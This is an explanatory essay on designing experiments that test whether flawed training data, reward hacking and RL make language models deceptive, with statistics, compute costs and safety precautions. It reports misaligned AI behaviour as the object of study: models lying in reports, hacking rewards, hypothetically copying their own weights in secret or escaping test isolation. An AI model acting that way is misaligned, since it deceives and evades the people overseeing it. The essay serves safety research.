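The study is about the effects of a kind of training, so each training run provides one observation, however many questions the team asks the resulting model. A thousand answers from one model are like a thousand measurements of one patient in a drug trial.

Suppose three training runs with flawed data produce models that deceive in 6%, 10% and 17% of 1,000 tasks each. The average is 11%. If the team treats the 3,000 answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval is 11% plus or minus 1.1 points. If it treats the three runs as the observations, their standard deviation is 5.6 points and the standard error is 5.6/√3 = 3.2 points. With only three observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3 instead of the usual 2, so the interval is 11% plus or minus about 14 points, which is more than ten times as wide and includes zero.

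More questions would barely help. With k runs and n answers per run, the variance of the average is

S²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn),

where S is the spread between the runs' true rates and p is the average rate. In the example, the first term is about 10 and the second about 0.3 (in squared percentage points). Asking ten times as many questions would reduce the second term to 0.03 and leave the first one unchanged.

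Many published intervals leave out the variation between training runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* trained each combination of model and dataset once, and the paper acknowledges that its intervals therefore understate the total uncertainty. Jose and Stastny did better by repeating each condition four or five times and recalculating their main results with one score per run. After learning to hack, the four models that were given the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and the five that were not scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to pick four runs out of nine, so if the documents made no difference, the chance that those four would score highest is 1 in 126, or about 0.008.

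By the same calculation, even a perfect separation between two groups of three seeds could occur by chance one time in ten. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and two of them separate the groups completely.

The number of runs a study needs depends on how much results vary between runs, which differs greatly between settings. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, and its accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, more than the effect of any data or training change the study tested. Detecting the largest of those effects, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per version, and an effect half that size about 40. Variation also depends on the measure, since all three models reasoned entirely in Greek despite their differences in accuracy.

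In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety*, the harmfulness of one small model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds, though every seed showed a large increase. Højmark and colleagues repeated a fine-tuning run five times with different samples of synthetic documents and got very similar results, but they did this in only one setting. RL seems less predictable, since the two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models in the UK study differed greatly on one test. The team should therefore measure the spread with a few repeated runs before deciding how many seeds to use.

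Suppose the pilot finds that the increase in deception has a standard deviation of 5.5 points between seeds. Comparing two single combinations, with three runs each, would give a margin of error of about 12.5 points. Comparing 12 runs with 12 would reduce the margin to about 4.8 points. The average effect of RL in the invented table was 4.5 points, so even the full plan would narrowly fail to establish that effect. The team would need more seeds, a larger dose of flawed text or a less variable test. Halving the margin would require about four times as many runs.

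### Behaviour too rare to observe

If a behaviour never appears in n independent trials, its true rate could still be above zero. With a rate of p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a behaviour never appears in 300 tests, the team can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1%. Some behaviours, such as an agent secretly copying its own weights, matter even at a rate of one in a million. To show that the rate is below that level, the team would need about 3 million tests without a case. At one GPU-minute per test, this would take 50,000 GPU-hours, more than two complete runs of the 7-billion-parameter model. Realistic agentic tasks take much longer than a minute each.

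Even 3 million tests would cover only one model and only the situations tested. The number of training runs is tiny by comparison. If none of three runs produces a deceptive model, up to 63% of such runs might still do so, at 95% confidence. With 24 runs, the limit is 12%. A study of this size can therefore measure common deception and compare training recipes, but it can't show that a recipe is safe. For rare behaviour, the team has to look for more frequent signs of the same tendency, or test in situations where the behaviour would be likely to appear.

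### What it would cost

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the computing time for each stage of Olmo 3. The table shows the GPU-hours for the final training of the Think models after pretraining.

| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | 4,848 | 29,058 |
| Long documents | 4,781 | 23,497 |
| SFT | 2,409 | 18,070 |
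| DPO | 286 | 661 |
| RL | 9,760 | 95,900 |
| Total | 22,084 | 167,186 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use, a run from SFT onwards costs about $25,000 for the smaller model and $229,000 for the larger one. The 24 runs with flawed data and the 24 runs paired with them would take about 595,000 GPU-hours, or $1.2 million.

The team could reduce the cost to about $830,000 by saving each model just before RL and using it as the run without RL. The two models would then share all their earlier training, which would make the comparison with and without RL more precise but leave only 12 separate training histories with flawed data instead of 24. In the worst case, the margin of error for the effects of stage and dilution would rise from 4.8 to 7.3 points.

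The final test on the 32-billion-parameter model, with three flawed runs from SFT onwards and three controls, would add about $1.4 million. This would bring the cost of the whole study to about $2.75 million, which is what Ettinger and colleagues estimate for the original Olmo 3 32B. The study would also take time, since the team's extended RL run for Olmo 3.1 lasted 21 days on 224 processors.

RL is expensive because the model writes long attempts, averaging over 10,000 tokens each for the Think models. Using the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers without long reasoning, would cut the cost of the six large runs to about $300,000. But long RL is one of the features most likely to distinguish a real pipeline from a small experiment, so the savings would come from the part of the study that matters most.

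These figures leave out tests, salaries and failed attempts, and failed attempts can cost more than everything else. Only 18% of the computing time for Olmo 3 went into the final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and failed runs. In each post-training stage, the final runs used less than a tenth of the computing time. A team that copies the published settings should avoid most of that expense, but not all of it, because it may have to adjust the settings for new data.

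A university group could afford the narrow fine-tuning and the 1-billion-parameter pilot, and perhaps a few runs of the 7-billion-parameter model. A government institute, a well-funded non-profit or an academic group with time on a public supercomputer could carry out the full plan. The UK AI Security Institute used Isambard, a cluster in Bristol, for most of its reward-hacking study, but says that models above 500 billion parameters would have taken significant effort with its computing budget.

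### What only companies can test

Even a perfect study of Olmo 3 would not show what the same flaw does to a frontier model. AI companies have the strongest models, the RL environments and data used to train them, and their users' conversations. Without access to these, Golechha and colleagues couldn't tell why their reproduction of Anthropic's result was weaker.

Companies could also do some of this work cheaply. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs account for only 10–23% of spending on research computing at three large AI companies. Much of the rest presumably goes into trying variations of a training recipe. A company that tested every variant for deception would pay only for the tests, and if two variants differed in only one dataset, one could serve as the control for the other.

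The simplest way for outsiders to get access to a company's models is a fine-tuning service, which lets anyone train a model on their own data. But the user's data always comes last in training, as in the small experiments, and the user may not get intermediate versions of the model. For example, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training the open models early, but had no saved intermediate versions of GPT-4o to test.

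A commissioned run would be more informative. The outside team would supply the flawed dataset, a harmless dataset for comparison, and the tests. The company would run the data through its own training pipeline and let the team test the resulting models through an interface, so it would not have to reveal its training recipe. The team would have to trust that the company had followed the plan, but could partly check this by including a third dataset with a known, easily visible effect.

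Researchers can also work inside the company, as Apollo Research in effect did when it tested saved versions of o3 with OpenAI. This gives them the most detail, but the company usually controls what they may publish. Both sides should agree in writing, before the first run, to publish the results whatever they are, because otherwise the published results will be mostly reassuring ones.

### The danger of building the models

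A 7-billion-parameter model that lies in its reports is not very dangerous, though it might harm someone who follows its medical advice, but a frontier model with the same tendency could do serious harm. It might escape its test environment, someone might steal it, or the company might pass the tendency on to other models by training them on its outputs. In 2026, tests that were supposed to be isolated turned out to have a working internet connection, so a plan that depends on isolation needs an independent check.

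Researchers have stronger reasons to limit the experiment when the model is larger. They can train it in a mild form of deception, such as exaggerating how thoroughly it checked something, instead of sabotage. They can also keep the weights on one secured cluster, bar the model from ordinary work, commit to stopping training if it reaches a set level of hacking ability, and delete the weights afterwards. These precautions make the study less realistic, because a model with no access to real systems has fewer opportunities to misbehave.

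Deleting the models also prevents other researchers from experimenting on them. Golechha and colleagues published theirs, and a reader who removed one model's written reasoning found that it still hacked in all 20 attempts. That is evidence that the reasoning wasn't producing the hack, and nobody could have obtained it from the paper alone. Publishing small models is usually worth the risk, but supervised access to the original copy seems safer for frontier models.

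### When a cheap study is better

Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of flawed text would take about 11 GPU-hours, based on the compute measured for SFT. One realistic run from SFT onwards therefore uses as much compute as more than 1,000 small experiments. The researcher also has less control over it, because each added stage brings more settings, more random variation and more ways to fail.

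A small study is the better choice for screening, or when one example would settle the question, such as whether a certain flaw can cause deception at all. A team with 50 suspicious datasets can fine-tune a small model on each of them with several seeds, then run only the worst few through a full training pipeline. This can miss a dataset whose effect appears only in large models or after RL, so the team should also run one or two datasets that looked harmless through the pipeline.

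Repeating training runs can also be more useful than making them more realistic. In the UK study's single runs, telling a model that hacking was acceptable didn't help. Jose and Stastny trained five models for each condition, on only 103 programming problems, and found that the same idea reduced misalignment to about the level of models that had never learned to hack. The difference may be real, since the UK study used a small Olmo model and Jose and Stastny used a much larger Llama. But an unlucky seed could also explain it, and a more realistic pipeline would not have ruled that out.

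A larger, more realistic study is worth running once small experiments have found an effect and someone has to decide what to do about it. For example, a developer that has bought a large medical dataset and found reckless advice in 1% of it has to decide whether to discard the data, clean it or rely on later training to counter the effect. Small experiments can show that the advice is a hazard, but the right choice depends on how much of the effect remains at the end of the developer's own pipeline.
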